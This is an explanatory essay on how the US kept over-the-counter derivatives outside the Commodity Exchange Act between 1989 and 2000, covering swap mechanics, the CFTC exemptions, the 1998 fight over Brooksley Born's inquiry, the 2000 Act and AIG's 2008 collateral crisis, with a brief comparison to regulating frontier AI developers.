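# The exemption of over-the-counter derivatives from regulation, and what it implies for early oversight of AI

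## What are over-the-counter derivatives, and what did US law say about them before 1998?

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of oil or whether a borrower defaults. Some derivatives trade on regulated exchanges, but two parties arrange an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative privately between themselves. Between 1989 and 2000, the United States chose, in several steps, to keep most OTC derivatives outside the rules that governed the exchanges. Supporters of that choice argued that rules would harm innovation, that the parties were experts who could look after themselves, and that the futures regulator lacked clear authority over the contracts. OTC derivatives were part of the 2008 financial crisis, though how large a part is still disputed.

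Most OTC derivatives are swaps, in which two parties exchange payments calculated by different rules.

### An interest-rate swap, step by step

Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a floating interest rate, one that moves with the market, and its managers fear that rates will rise. They sign a five-year swap with a dealer, usually a large bank that stands ready to take either side of a contract. Each year the company owes the dealer 5% of $100 million, and the dealer owes the company the floating rate on the same amount.

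In the first year the floating rate is 5%, so both sides owe $5 million and no money changes hands. The rate then rises to 6% and stays there. The dealer now owes $6 million a year and the company still owes $5 million, so the dealer pays the company the difference, $1 million a year. That covers the extra $1 million a year the company owes its lender, so the company in effect still pays 5%, as its managers wanted. If the rate had fallen to 4% instead, the company would have paid the dealer $1 million a year. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a background paper for Congress, describes turning floating-rate debt into fixed-rate debt as a typical use of a swap. Other users have no debt to protect and use swaps to bet on where rates will go.

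The $100 million is the swap's notional amount, which the parties use to calculate their payments but never exchange. The company stands to gain only four more payments of $1 million, worth about $3.5 million today when discounted at 6%. The gap is similar across the whole market. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a consultation paper from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, cited an estimate that the market value of OTC derivatives was about 3% of their notional amount. At that ratio, the $28.7 trillion of interest-rate and currency contracts outstanding in mid-1997 would have had a market value of a little over $860 billion.

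The smaller figure can mislead too, because it holds only for one moment. If the floating rate in the example went to 10%, the four remaining payments would be $5 million each and the swap would be worth nearly $16 million. Notional amounts give some idea of how fast the market grew and how it compared with the exchanges, though they are a poor measure of danger. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, reported in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* that OTC derivatives totaled $80 trillion worldwide at the end of 1998, compared with $13.5 trillion for futures and options on exchanges.

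### What happens if the other side fails

The dealer is the company's counterparty, meaning the other party to its contract. If the dealer goes bankrupt with four years left on the swap, the company loses payments worth about $3.5 million and is exposed to the floating rate again. It could sign a new swap with another dealer, but only at the new market rate of 6%. The risk of such a loss is called counterparty risk. The dealer faces it too, since it would lose money if rates fell and the company went bankrupt.

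Collateral is the usual protection. The losing side hands over cash or securities to back its promise, and hands over more as the loss grows. With full collateral, the dealer in the example would have transferred about $3.5 million once rates reached 6%, and the company could keep that money if the dealer then collapsed. The parties decided whether a swap required collateral. Before 2010, some OTC contracts required it and others did not, and the industry's own collateral standards were voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025).

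In clearing, a clearinghouse becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and guarantees both sides. It protects itself with collateral, which futures traders call margin. Suppose two traders make a futures contract for 1,000 barrels of oil at $55, and each first deposits perhaps $2,750. The next day oil rises to $60, so the seller has lost $5,000 and must pay that before trading resumes. If she doesn't, her broker can close her position. Even if she keeps losing money for weeks, she has to pay as she goes, so a huge unpaid loss is unlikely to build up. Swap traders had to judge their counterparties' creditworthiness for themselves, while futures traders, as Jickling points out, need not care about it.

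Unlike clearing alone, exchange trading provides public prices and standard contracts, which let a trader get out at any time by taking the opposite position. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2010, traders in the OTC market generally had no duty to disclose the price, terms or even existence of a contract to a regulator or anyone else.

None of this makes the underlying bet safer, and clearing concentrates in the clearing house the risks that it removes from everyone else. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel jumped 230% in a day. The London Metal Exchange halted trading and cancelled trades because, by its own later account, margin calls would probably have pushed 12 of its 45 clearing members into default. Standard contracts also don't suit some users. The company in the example wants a swap whose dates and amounts match its loan, which a private contract can provide.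 Private contracts can also cover quite different risks. Credit default swaps, for example, pay out when a borrower defaults, and they figure heavily in accounts of the 2008 financial crisis.

### The exchange-trading rule

The law that caused the trouble was originally about grain futures. Futures are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. American futures trading began with grain in the mid-1800s and attracted swindlers. Some ran "bucket shops", which took customers' orders, never placed them on the market, and closed when prices moved against the shop. Congress passed the Grain Futures Act in 1922 and amended it into the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936. Both laws allowed futures in certain farm commodities to trade only on government-approved exchanges, which had to guard against manipulation and fraud to win approval.

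In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and replaced the law's list of commodities with a definition that covered nearly anything, including "all services, rights, and interests" in which people dealt in futures. Congress knew that the exchanges were about to offer futures on bonds and interest rates, and it wanted one regulator for all futures trading, but it did not foresee swaps.

GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1997), a report from the audit office of Congress, explains that this led to a problem because the Act never defined a futures contract. The CFTC and the courts had to work out a definition. They looked for a price fixed at the start that bound both sides, a purpose of shifting the risk of price changes, and the possibility of settling by an offsetting contract instead of delivery. A contract could meet this definition without being traded on an exchange, but exchange trading was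 what made a futures contract legal.

The invented swap above fixes a rate at the outset and shifts the risk of a change in rates, so a court could have decided that it was a future. The swap would then have been illegal, because it was made away from an exchange, and a court would not enforce an illegal contract. The dealer, who owes $1 million a year, would have had a motive to ask for such a ruling. The company could then have lost everything it was due, even though the dealer was able to pay.

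The CFTC itself might also have brought a case. A ruling against one swap would have cast doubt on others like it, so a single lawsuit might have unsettled the whole market. Dealers wanted legal certainty, meaning confidence that a contract was lawful and that a court would enforce it.

GAO wrote in 1997 that neither the CFTC, the courts nor Congress had definitively settled whether swaps were futures. This legal uncertainty did not stop the market from growing. Jickling suggests why regulators allowed this growth during the 1980s. The big swap dealers were banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers whom the CFTC supervised. Bank regulators may have welcomed a new source of income for banks that had lost heavily on commercial and international loans. Securities firms tended to put their swaps business into affiliates over which their own regulator had little authority.

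### The exceptions, 1974 to 1993

The first exception dates from 1974, the same year as the wide definition. Treasury officials noticed that the new wording would cover private dealing in government bonds and foreign currency. They said these markets were for professionals and worked well without close supervision. Congress agreed, and the Treasury Amendment took transactions in foreign currency, government securities and a few other instruments out of the Act, unless they were futures sold on "a board of trade". That phrase caused years of litigation because the Act defined a board of trade so loosely that it could cover almost any group of people in the business of buying and selling. GAO found that the amendment did not cover many swaps. These swaps also could not use an older exception for forwards, which are private contracts to deliver goods later, because swaps usually end in a cash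 payment rather than a delivery.

By 1989 the CFTC wanted to reassure the swap market but had no power to exempt a future from the exchange-trading rule, so it issued a policy statement. The CFTC acknowledged that most swaps had some features of futures but said that regulating them as futures was not appropriate. It would not regulate a swap as a future if the parties had tailored its terms individually, had signed it in connection with their line of business, and had not marketed it to the public. The swap also could not use exchange-style offset, a clearing organisation or a margin system.

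That last condition made sense as legal drafting, because the CFTC was trying to tell swaps from futures and clearing was one of the things that set futures apart. But its effect on safety was perverse. A swap qualified for lighter treatment partly by lacking the protections that make exchange trading less dangerous, and dealers who tried to add a clearinghouse risked turning their contracts into illegal futures.

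Another weakness of the statement was that it bound only the CFTC, so a party that lost money on a swap could still go to court. In April 1990 a federal judge ruled in a case about contracts for Brent crude oil from the North Sea. The traders said the contracts were forwards, since every one required delivery. The judge held that they were futures, because traders had the opportunity to offset them and commonly did. That September the CFTC responded with an interpretation calling the same contracts forwards, over the dissent of one commissioner. The case was not about swaps, but swap dealers could see that a court might call their contracts futures too.

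Congress responded with the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, which let the CFTC exempt almost any contract from almost all of the Commodity Exchange Act. An exemption had to serve the public interest, cover only "appropriate persons", and leave the CFTC and the exchanges able to do their jobs. The CFTC could attach any conditions it chose. It could also grant an exemption without first deciding whether the contract was a future. This mattered because a finding that swaps were futures would have put every swap outside the exemption at legal risk. Swaps on shares were outside it because the 1992 law kept an earlier division of authority between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of stocks and bonds.

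The CFTC used its new power within three months. The swap exemption, published in the Federal Register (1993), the government's journal of new rules, reached back to October 1974 and covered any swap that met four conditions:

- Both parties were "eligible swap participants". Banks, insurers and governments qualified automatically. A company generally needed more than $10 million in assets, or $1 million in net worth if it was using the swap in its business. An individual needed more than $10 million in assets. The CFTC treated these sums as a sign of financial sophistication.
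- The swap was not one of a class of interchangeable contracts with standardised economic terms, such as the notional amount, the payment dates and the rates.
- The creditworthiness of the parties was a material consideration in the deal. This ruled out central clearing, which makes the other side's credit irrelevant.
- The parties did not trade the swap on a "multilateral transaction execution facility", meaning a system on which many members can accept one another's offers. In plain terms, no swaps exchange.

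The parties could now use collateral between themselves more freely than under the 1989 statement. The Federal Reserve wanted the CFTC to allow clearing as well. The CFTC agreed that a swaps clearinghouse could be useful, but none existed yet, and the agency preferred to wait for a specific proposal.

The CFTC argued that the exemption would do no harm, citing more than a decade of swap trading in which defaults appeared low and allegations of fraud did not seem to be a problem. That was a fair reading of the record in January 1993, but nobody had a duty to keep that record.

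### What the exemption kept

The 1993 exemption left in place the Act's bans on fraud and on manipulating market prices. The CFTC had first proposed to exempt swaps from the fraud provisions, but restored them after the futures exchanges objected.

Those bans were awkward to use because they applied to swaps only as far as the Act itself did, and the CFTC had carefully avoided saying whether the Act applied. In December 1994 the CFTC and the SEC acted together against BT Securities, a dealer that had misled a customer about its swaps. According to GAO, the CFTC avoided calling any of the swaps futures. It charged the firm as a trading adviser instead, then issued a news release saying that the case did not affect the enforceability of swaps. The CFTC also proposed a separate anti-fraud rule for exempt swaps, but did not adopt it after other regulators and market participants complained that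 it would imply that swaps were futures.

The exchanges had raised a larger objection in 1993, arguing that if the aim was legal certainty, the CFTC needed only to lift the exchange-trading rule and could leave the rest of the Act in place. The CFTC answered that Congress had intended something broader. The exchanges competed with swap dealers and had strong reason to want them regulated, and much of the Act would have suited private contracts badly. But the exchanges were right that legal certainty and supervision were separate questions. The government could make a swap enforceable and still supervise it. Congress had let the CFTC attach conditions to an exemption, and a duty to report trades, for example, would not have made any contract less certain. In much of the later debate, people treated the two questions as one, and those who wanted legal certainty usually got an exemption from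 supervision as well.

By 2000, in Jickling's judgement, the financial swap market met only the first of the exemption's four conditions. Many swaps had become standardised and interchangeable, and firms had introduced or proposed exchanges and clearinghouses for them. The old doubt about whether swaps were enforceable had returned, and a public dispute over how to address it had begun in 1998.

### Forbearance, and the same choice for AI

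In banking, "regulatory forbearance" means that a supervisor declines to enforce an existing rule, for example by letting a bank with too little capital stay open in the hope that it recovers. The history of swaps fits a wider sense of the term, which is a deliberate choice not to make or apply binding rules for an activity that government could regulate. The 1989 statement comes close to the banking sense, since the CFTC promised not to bring cases under a law that might well have applied. The 1993 exemption is forbearance only in the wider sense, because the CFTC lawfully lifted the rules and left little to enforce. The term doesn't imply that the choice was right or wrong. Officials may hold back because they lack evidence or expect a rule to do more harm than good, and sometimes they are right.

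Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. Governments could regulate those developers while the technology is still changing fast, or rely on general law and the developers' own promises. Officials likewise had to decide whether to regulate swaps, a new and valuable activity, before anyone could show how much harm they might do.

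## How did Washington decide between 1998 and 2000 to exempt these contracts?

In April 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked the heads of the other financial regulators whether the government was doing enough to oversee OTC derivatives. She was considering asking the public the same question. By the end of 2000 Congress had passed a law that removed most of these contracts from the CFTC's jurisdiction.

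### The April meeting

*How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the meeting. The Washington group found handwritten notes among papers from the Clinton Presidential Library. It is unclear who took the notes or whether they record anyone's exact words, so they are more reliable evidence of each official's position than of his or her wording.

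According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the "financial community" was "petrified" at the idea of the CFTC overseeing contracts it had previously exempted. He warned of uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions, and said that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would state publicly that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Born took him to be asking the CFTC not to uphold the law. Rubin also said he did not disagree with the substance of what she was doing, but thought there was a better way to proceed.

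Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, said that regulators and the industry saw the CFTC's position as disastrous for markets. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, thought it "problematic" for the CFTC to discuss changes in public without the other agencies' support. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that regulation could suppress the business or send it to London. He said that once officials began changing the rules, they would not be able to reverse the process.

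Born had not proposed a rule, so the objections were mostly to her asking whether one was needed. An official who fears a bad rule can wait and oppose it, but if merely asking does damage, no agency can safely find out whether it needs a rule. Sarah Rosen, an adviser on Clinton's National Economic Council, complained of this in an email about testimony the Treasury had prepared. By the Treasury's argument, she wrote, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

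### What the CFTC asked

Born went ahead. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued a concept release, which is a request for comment that an agency publishes before it has anything to propose. The CFTC asked 75 questions, 70 of them under ten headings:

- **Eligible transactions:** should the 1993 exemption cover standardised, interchangeable swaps, and were its terms clear enough?
- **Eligible participants:** should the list of people and firms allowed to use exempt swaps grow or shrink?
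- **Clearing:** should the CFTC permit clearinghouses for swaps, and with what safeguards?
- **Trading systems:** should it permit exchange-like systems for swaps, and on what terms?
- **Registration:** should dealers register, or simply file a notice saying who they were?
- **Capital:** did dealers need a minimum cushion of their own money?
- **Internal controls:** should there be guidelines for how firms measured and managed their risks?
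- **Sales practices:** what should dealers have to tell their customers?
- **Recordkeeping:** should anyone have to keep records of swaps, and which ones?
- **Reporting:** should anyone have to send information about swaps to the CFTC?

The last five questions were about self-regulation, including whether industry bodies could do some of this work instead.

The CFTC was asking whether to relax the exemption's existing bans on clearing and trading systems. Swap dealers did not have to register with the CFTC, meet its capital requirements, keep records for it or report to it, and it was also asking whether they should. Even so, it thought that capital rules, for example, might be unnecessary, because swap users were sophisticated and many dealers already had to meet another regulator's capital standards. It expected to defer to other agencies where they had adequate programmes.

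The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". It said it would publish any new restrictions for another round of comment before adopting them, and would apply them only to future contracts. All existing exemptions stayed in force.

Dealers had reason to expect new rules anyway. The CFTC had written of "explosive growth" in the market and of mounting losses even among large and sophisticated users, and it had asked a dozen questions about sales practices. Barbara Holum, the only one of the four commissioners to vote against the release, agreed that it was time to review the exemptions. But she objected that the CFTC had gone further and explored areas of regulation that might not suit an OTC market.

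### The other regulators' objection

Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt replied the same day with a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" about the release and its possible consequences. They seriously questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction, worried about reports that the release might increase legal uncertainty about some contracts, and said they were prepared to pursue legislation. Their position was milder than what Rubin had threatened in April, because they questioned how far the CFTC's authority went but did not deny that it had any.

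By June, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from making any such rules until after the 2000 fiscal year, according to the Project On Government Oversight. A separate House bill, H.R. 4062, would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury Secretary's permission before proposing a rule on swaps.

In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), Born opposed the House bill before the House banking committee on 24 July. Six days later, in testimony with the same title, she opposed the Treasury's draft before the Senate agriculture committee.

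She first disputed the claim that the release had disrupted the market and driven business abroad. She said that CFTC staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none, and that officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve could not cite any when they testified the week before. She did not believe that a "robust, multi-trillion dollar market" was so fragile that an inquiry would disrupt it. Figures that the Working Group later published support her view, since the notional amount of OTC derivatives worldwide grew by 11% in the second half of 1998. That growth is decent evidence that a list of questions did little harm, though it can't show what a rule would have done.

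Greenspan had argued that the Commodity Exchange Act was written for grain futures and was of little use for financial contracts. Born answered that Congress had amended the Act repeatedly since then, and that financial contracts now made up almost 75% of trading on the exchanges it governed. She also cited a 1994 letter in which the Working Group told Congress that the CFTC could always add conditions to its swap exemption if they proved warranted.

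Her most awkward point for Rubin was that he had already declined a narrower study. GAO had recommended that the Working Group study how dealers sold OTC derivatives. In a March 1998 letter, Rubin declined on the group's behalf, explaining that it had no independent budget and that each regulator would decide its own role. Four months later, the Treasury wanted Congress to assign the same group a much broader study and to stop the CFTC from acting in the meantime. The SEC would have stayed free to finish its own new rules for derivatives dealers.

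Born also warned that the wording of both bills might block enforcement cases. The CFTC had just imposed $150 million in penalties and restitution on Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, for manipulating copper prices partly through OTC derivatives, and was still investigating others. As a concession, she said the commission had decided on 24 July not to propose or issue new rules on swaps before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency.

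### The ban on new rules

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. On September 30 the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked the Working Group to study OTC derivatives and recommend legislation.

In October 1998, Congress used a clause in a large spending bill to limit the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999. The clause also froze the legal status of swaps that relied on the existing exemptions. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets later recorded that three of its four members, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, had asked for the clause.

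The ban was much weaker than the July bills, because it had a fixed end date and gave the Treasury no veto. Born had already offered to pause until Congress reconvened in January, and the ban extended that pause by less than three months. Its main effect was political, because it showed Born's small agency that Congress would side with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve against it. The ban expired in March 1999, and Born left in June. Her successor, William Rainer, supported excluding swaps from the Act.

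### What the Working Group recommended

Williams (1999), in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, a memo for the White House's economic advisers, reported in October that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences. Summers, by now Treasury Secretary, signed the final report on 9 November 1999 with Greenspan, Levitt and Rainer. They had found "no compelling evidence" of problems with private swaps that would justify regulation under the Commodity Exchange Act. Their recommendations to Congress were:

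- **Private swaps.** Exclude from the Act any swap that two eligible parties make on their own account, including swaps on shares and bonds. Drop the condition that terms must not be standard. Consider admitting only individuals with at least $25 million in investments.
- **Commodities of finite supply.** Do not extend the exclusion to swaps on physical goods with a limited supply, such as crops and metals. Leave the CFTC its power to exempt those when it finds an exemption to be in the public interest.
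- **Enforceability.** Stop a party from escaping a losing swap on the ground that it did not meet the terms of an exclusion, and shield swaps from state laws against gambling and bucket shops.
- **Electronic trading.** Exclude trading systems on which eligible parties deal only for themselves, again leaving out commodities of finite supply.
- **Clearing.** Allow clearinghouses for OTC derivatives, but require each to have a regulator: the CFTC, the SEC, a banking agency or a foreign authority with adequate standards.
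- **Currencies and government bonds.** Replace the troublesome phrase "board of trade" in the Treasury Amendment with "organized exchange", and let the CFTC pursue bucket shops that sell currency futures to the public.
- **Hybrids.** For securities and bank deposits with a derivative built into them, confirm the authority of the SEC and the bank regulators, and make clear that the ban on futures in single shares does not apply to exempted hybrids.
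- **Futures exchanges.** Give the CFTC explicit power to lighten the rules for financial futures, and have it work out with the SEC whether to allow futures on single shares.
- **Dealers.** Give regulators more power to get information about the unregulated affiliates of securities firms and futures brokers, and improve the bankruptcy rules for netting, which lets a firm offset what it owes a failed counterparty against what it is due.

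The group wanted supervision wherever clearing would concentrate risk, so its proposal would not have left the whole market alone. Greenspan declined to endorse the extra power to get information about dealers, though he deferred to the agencies that would use it.

The group made an exception for dealers that belonged to insurers, finance companies or energy companies. No banking or securities regulator supervised these firms. The group advised against new legislation for them because their market share was small and their counterparties seemed to be restraining them. It proposed only to keep monitoring them. Its description of these dealers was reasonable in 1999, but their market share could grow. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in late 2001, and the government rescued AIG, an insurer, in 2008.

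The four officials also said that some OTC markets might need regulation later. Williams noted that they left open who would do the regulating.

### Are financial markets too deep to manipulate?

The Working Group treated wheat and interest rates differently because of how people manipulate markets. Suppose a trader quietly buys most of the wheat available for delivery in Chicago, and also buys futures that oblige other people to deliver wheat to her. When the contracts fall due, the sellers have to buy the wheat from her at whatever price she sets. This scheme, called a corner, works because the supply of wheat is limited.

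The Working Group argued that most OTC derivatives were hard to use for manipulation because they end in a cash payment, based on a price from a separate and very active market where the supply is close to unlimited. It thought it "highly unlikely", for example, that anyone could use interest-rate swaps to manipulate interest rates. Grain merchants rely on futures prices to set their own prices, but other people did not rely on swap prices in this way. The group thought the danger was real for crops and metals, and Sumitomo's copper trading was a recent example.

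The argument holds for corners, but a trader whose contract pays out according to a published number can also cheat by tampering with the number. Many interest-rate swaps used LIBOR, a benchmark based on daily estimates that a small panel of banks submitted of their own borrowing costs. In 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for false submissions, some of which its derivatives traders had requested to help their own positions. The depth of the market gave no protection, because the number came from a few people at a few banks. The traders usually wanted small changes, which was much less drastic than cornering wheat, but small changes add up to large sums on contracts of that size.

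A bigger problem is that manipulation was only one reason to regulate. Greenspan told senators in February 2000 that the main purposes of the Commodity Exchange Act were to deter manipulation and to protect investors from fraud and other unfair practices. If he was right, and expert traders don't need protecting, the Act serves no purpose in the swap market. Rainer reasoned similarly. But Born had told senators in 1998 that the Act and its rules also served to control systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure spreads through the financial system. That danger exists even if nobody can corner interest rates. To control it, the Working Group relied mainly on traders to scrutinize one another, and on clearinghouses if anyone chose to build them.

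### Exemption or exclusion

Until 2000, swaps had an exemption, which the CFTC had granted and could change. The Working Group wanted an exclusion, which would take swaps out of the Act altogether, so that only Congress could bring them back. The difference came up at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry on 10 February 2000, transcribed in *President's Working Group Report of OTC Derivatives* (2000).

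Senator Tom Harkin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Summers what would happen if a problem appeared, since the CFTC could respond at once under an exemption, but an exclusion would require an act of Congress, which would take "a long time". Summers agreed that an exemption was more flexible, but said the flexibility was the problem, because traders who knew a regulator might use it would be less sure of their contracts and might book them abroad.

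Summers's argument was reasonable for exemptions that a regulator can withdraw, but weaker for rules that apply only to future contracts, which the CFTC had promised in 1998. Congress could also have made existing swaps enforceable regardless of what the CFTC did later. Nobody on the committee pressed him on this.

### Who wanted the bill

The five people from outside government on the witness list that day represented the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (the swap dealers' trade body), a coalition of commercial and investment banks, and the three big futures exchanges. The regulators had been lobbying too. Senator Richard Lugar, the chairman, recalled that members of the Working Group had come to him individually to express distress that the CFTC might act alone.

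The exchanges had objected to parts of the 1993 exemption, but by 2000 they were asking for lighter rules themselves. The bill would let them run less regulated markets for professionals and list futures on single shares. That left no well-funded group with a strong reason to oppose the bill.

Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's resistance was insurmountable. The April notes give that some support, since he said then that he had no quarrel with the substance. But in 1998 his department had drafted a bill to stop the one agency that was trying to regulate them.

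### How it passed

Congress had a loose deadline because the CFTC's legal authorisation ran out on 30 September 2000. The House passed a version of the bill in October by 377 votes to 4. Negotiators then revised it, and in December the new text went into an omnibus spending bill. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (Jickling, 2003) describes passing that bill as the last act of the 106th Congress. President Clinton signed it on 21 December.

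Committees had held hearings on the subject for more than two years, and the House had voted on its own bill. But in December members voted on the final derivatives text only as part of a budget package. The claim that the law slipped through unnoticed is therefore only partly true.

### What the 2000 Act did

Congress sorted commodities into three classes:

| What the contract is based on | The Working Group's advice | The 2000 Act |
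|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, currencies, securities and other financial measures | Exclude from the Commodity Exchange Act | Excludes them |
| Farm products | Keep under the CFTC | Keeps them on regulated exchanges unless the CFTC makes an exception |
| Everything else, mainly energy and metals | Keep under the CFTC, which could grant exemptions | Exempts them from most of the Commodity Exchange Act |

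The exclusion for financial contracts covered trades among "eligible contract participants", such as financial institutions, businesses above a certain size, governments, and individuals with more than $10 million in assets. Congress did not adopt the suggested $25 million threshold for individuals. Swaps no longer needed individually negotiated terms. Firms could build electronic trading systems and clearinghouses for them, but the clearinghouses had to accept oversight. Congress also overrode, or pre-empted, state gambling and bucket-shop laws for these contracts and protected swaps from challenge by parties trying to escape their losses.

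Congress did less on disclosure than the Working Group had advised. According to Jickling, the Act did not require unregulated dealers to disclose information.

In another respect, Congress went further than the Working Group had asked. Some swaps, including many credit default swaps, are based on shares or bonds, so the SEC might have claimed authority over them once the CFTC was excluded. Congress let the SEC pursue fraud in these swaps but barred it from requiring reports or records to prevent fraud.

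### Energy and metals

The treatment of energy and metals departed furthest from the Working Group's advice. All four regulators had recommended that the exclusion not cover commodities with a finite supply. They did not object to private energy contracts as such, but they wanted the CFTC to decide case by case which to exempt. They were content with the exemption it had granted some energy contracts in 1993, on condition that everyone involved was in the energy business and traded on their own behalf.

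Congress itself made the decision by creating two exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Enron Loophole* (2008). The first covered private contracts that eligible participants made away from any trading system, which stayed subject to some of the bans on fraud and manipulation. The second covered trades on electronic systems between "eligible commercial entities", roughly large firms that handle a commodity or trade its risks as a business. An online natural gas market could now operate under almost none of the rules that applied to a futures exchange trading much the same contract.

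People called this the Enron loophole because Enron was a large unregulated dealer in energy derivatives. Energy and metals had their own category well before December, which complicates the story that someone slipped the loophole in at the last minute. U.S. Congress' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a House committee's report on an earlier version of the bill, already lists a section called "Transactions in exempt commodities", although the heading doesn't prove that the section's terms were the same as in the final law.

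Many members seem not to have understood how far the final terms went. In a Senate speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Energy Policy Act of 2003*, a supporter of closing the gap said that colleagues had expected these commodities to be exempt from most of the Commodity Exchange Act, but not from oversight by every agency. The speaker blamed the lack of oversight for harm to consumers and cited a finding by the federal energy regulator about Enron's conduct. People who voted for a law that later looked bad have an obvious reason to say they misunderstood it. Still, the regulators had unanimously advised against this exemption, so anyone who assumed the bill followed their advice would have been wrong about it.

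### Did the Act deregulate anything?

Defenders of the Act say it clarified the law and removed no regulation. The CFTC had never really supervised swaps, as its 1989 statement and 1993 exemption showed. According to Rainer, Congress had told the CFTC in 1992 not to regulate swaps between sophisticated parties. Jickling, who wrote for Congress and was not arguing for either side, called the Act a "codification" of the market's unregulated status.

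The 2000 exemption changed little for an ordinary interest-rate swap between two banks. In both 1999 and 2001, neither bank had to register with the CFTC, hold capital under its rules or report the trade to it. Letting dealers standardise swaps largely legalised what they were already doing.

The view that the law was a clarification is less convincing for the powers that regulators had held in reserve. For financial swaps, the exclusion ended the bans on fraud and manipulation that the 1993 exemption had kept. Rainer thought this was a small loss because the bans were so awkward to use. Yet the CFTC brought cases against BT Securities and Sumitomo while swaps were still under the exemption. The limits on the SEC and the exemption for electronic energy trading were also new, so they did not clarify existing law.

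The largest change, which Harkin had asked about, was to the CFTC's power to make dealers report their swaps. In 1999 the CFTC could have required reports by amending its own exemption after a period for public comment. From 2001 it needed a new law to do so for financial swaps, and Congress did not pass one until 2010.

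## How much did the exemption contribute to the crisis of 2008?

The strongest evidence that the exemption did harm comes from American International Group (AIG), an insurer with more than $1 trillion in assets that nearly went bankrupt in September 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities, which meant that it promised, for a regular fee, to cover the buyers' losses if the securities defaulted.

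### How a seller of protection runs out of cash

Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of mortgage bonds, which pass homeowners' payments on to investors, and an insurer promises to cover the bank's loss if the bonds default. (These figures are invented.) The insurer charges 0.12% a year, or $1.2 million. The insurer puts up no money, and its managers think a default is almost impossible, so they see the fee as free income.

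House prices then fall, and investors will pay only 70 cents for each dollar of the bonds. The bonds haven't missed a payment. But a default now looks much more likely, so the insurer's promise has become a large liability. If the contract requires full collateral, the insurer has to hand over $300 million, equal to 250 years of fees. It will get the money back if the bonds recover, but it has to find the cash now.

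Many contracts delay collateral payments with a threshold. For example, the insurer might owe no collateral until the bonds have lost 8% of their value, as long as it keeps a high credit rating. With the bonds at 93 cents on the dollar, it owes nothing. If a rating agency then downgrades it, the threshold disappears and the insurer owes $70 million at once, although the price of the bonds hasn't changed. It loses cash just as lenders start to doubt that it can repay them, which can lead to another downgrade.

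McDonald and Paulson (2015) point out in *AIG in Hindsight* that selling protection on bonds is much like borrowing money to buy them. Either way, the investor earns a margin if the bonds pay and bears the loss if they don't. But a firm that borrows $1 billion shows the debt on its balance sheet, while AIG's swaps did not appear there directly. When a threshold let AIG delay posting collateral, the buyers were in effect lending it the money.

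### AIG's swaps

AIG sold its swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. The subsidiary wrote its first credit default swap in 1998, two years before the 2000 Act, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the bailouts.

By the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps that protected buyers against losses on $527 billion of debt. Most of these swaps were fairly safe. Those on about $379 billion of the debt mainly helped European banks reduce the capital their regulators required, and AIG reported a loss of only about 0.1% on them in its 2008 accounts. Another $70 billion was corporate debt.

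The remaining $78 billion was on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a security backed by a pool of other debts, often mortgage securities, and divided into layers, with the bottom layers taking the first losses. AIG insured the top layer, which would lose money only after losses had wiped out every layer below it, including some rated AAA, the highest possible rating. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on these swaps.

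His models estimated the chance of default but did not account for collateral demands. AIG took no capital charge when it booked the swaps, and no regulator required it to hold reserves against them. At the end of 2005 the subsidiary decided to stop insuring new CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, because lending standards were getting worse. But it did little to hedge the swaps it had already sold. Managers of some insured CDOs could also replace old mortgage securities with newer ones, so AIG was exposed to some of the bad loans it had tried to avoid.

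Buyers began to demand collateral in the summer of 2007. Their contracts varied a lot. Goldman Sachs, with $17 billion of protection, had a 4% threshold while AIG Financial Products kept a high rating. The French bank Société Générale had $18.6 billion and an 8% threshold. McDonald and Paulson give the totals for AIG's CDO swaps as the crisis came to a head:

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
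|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

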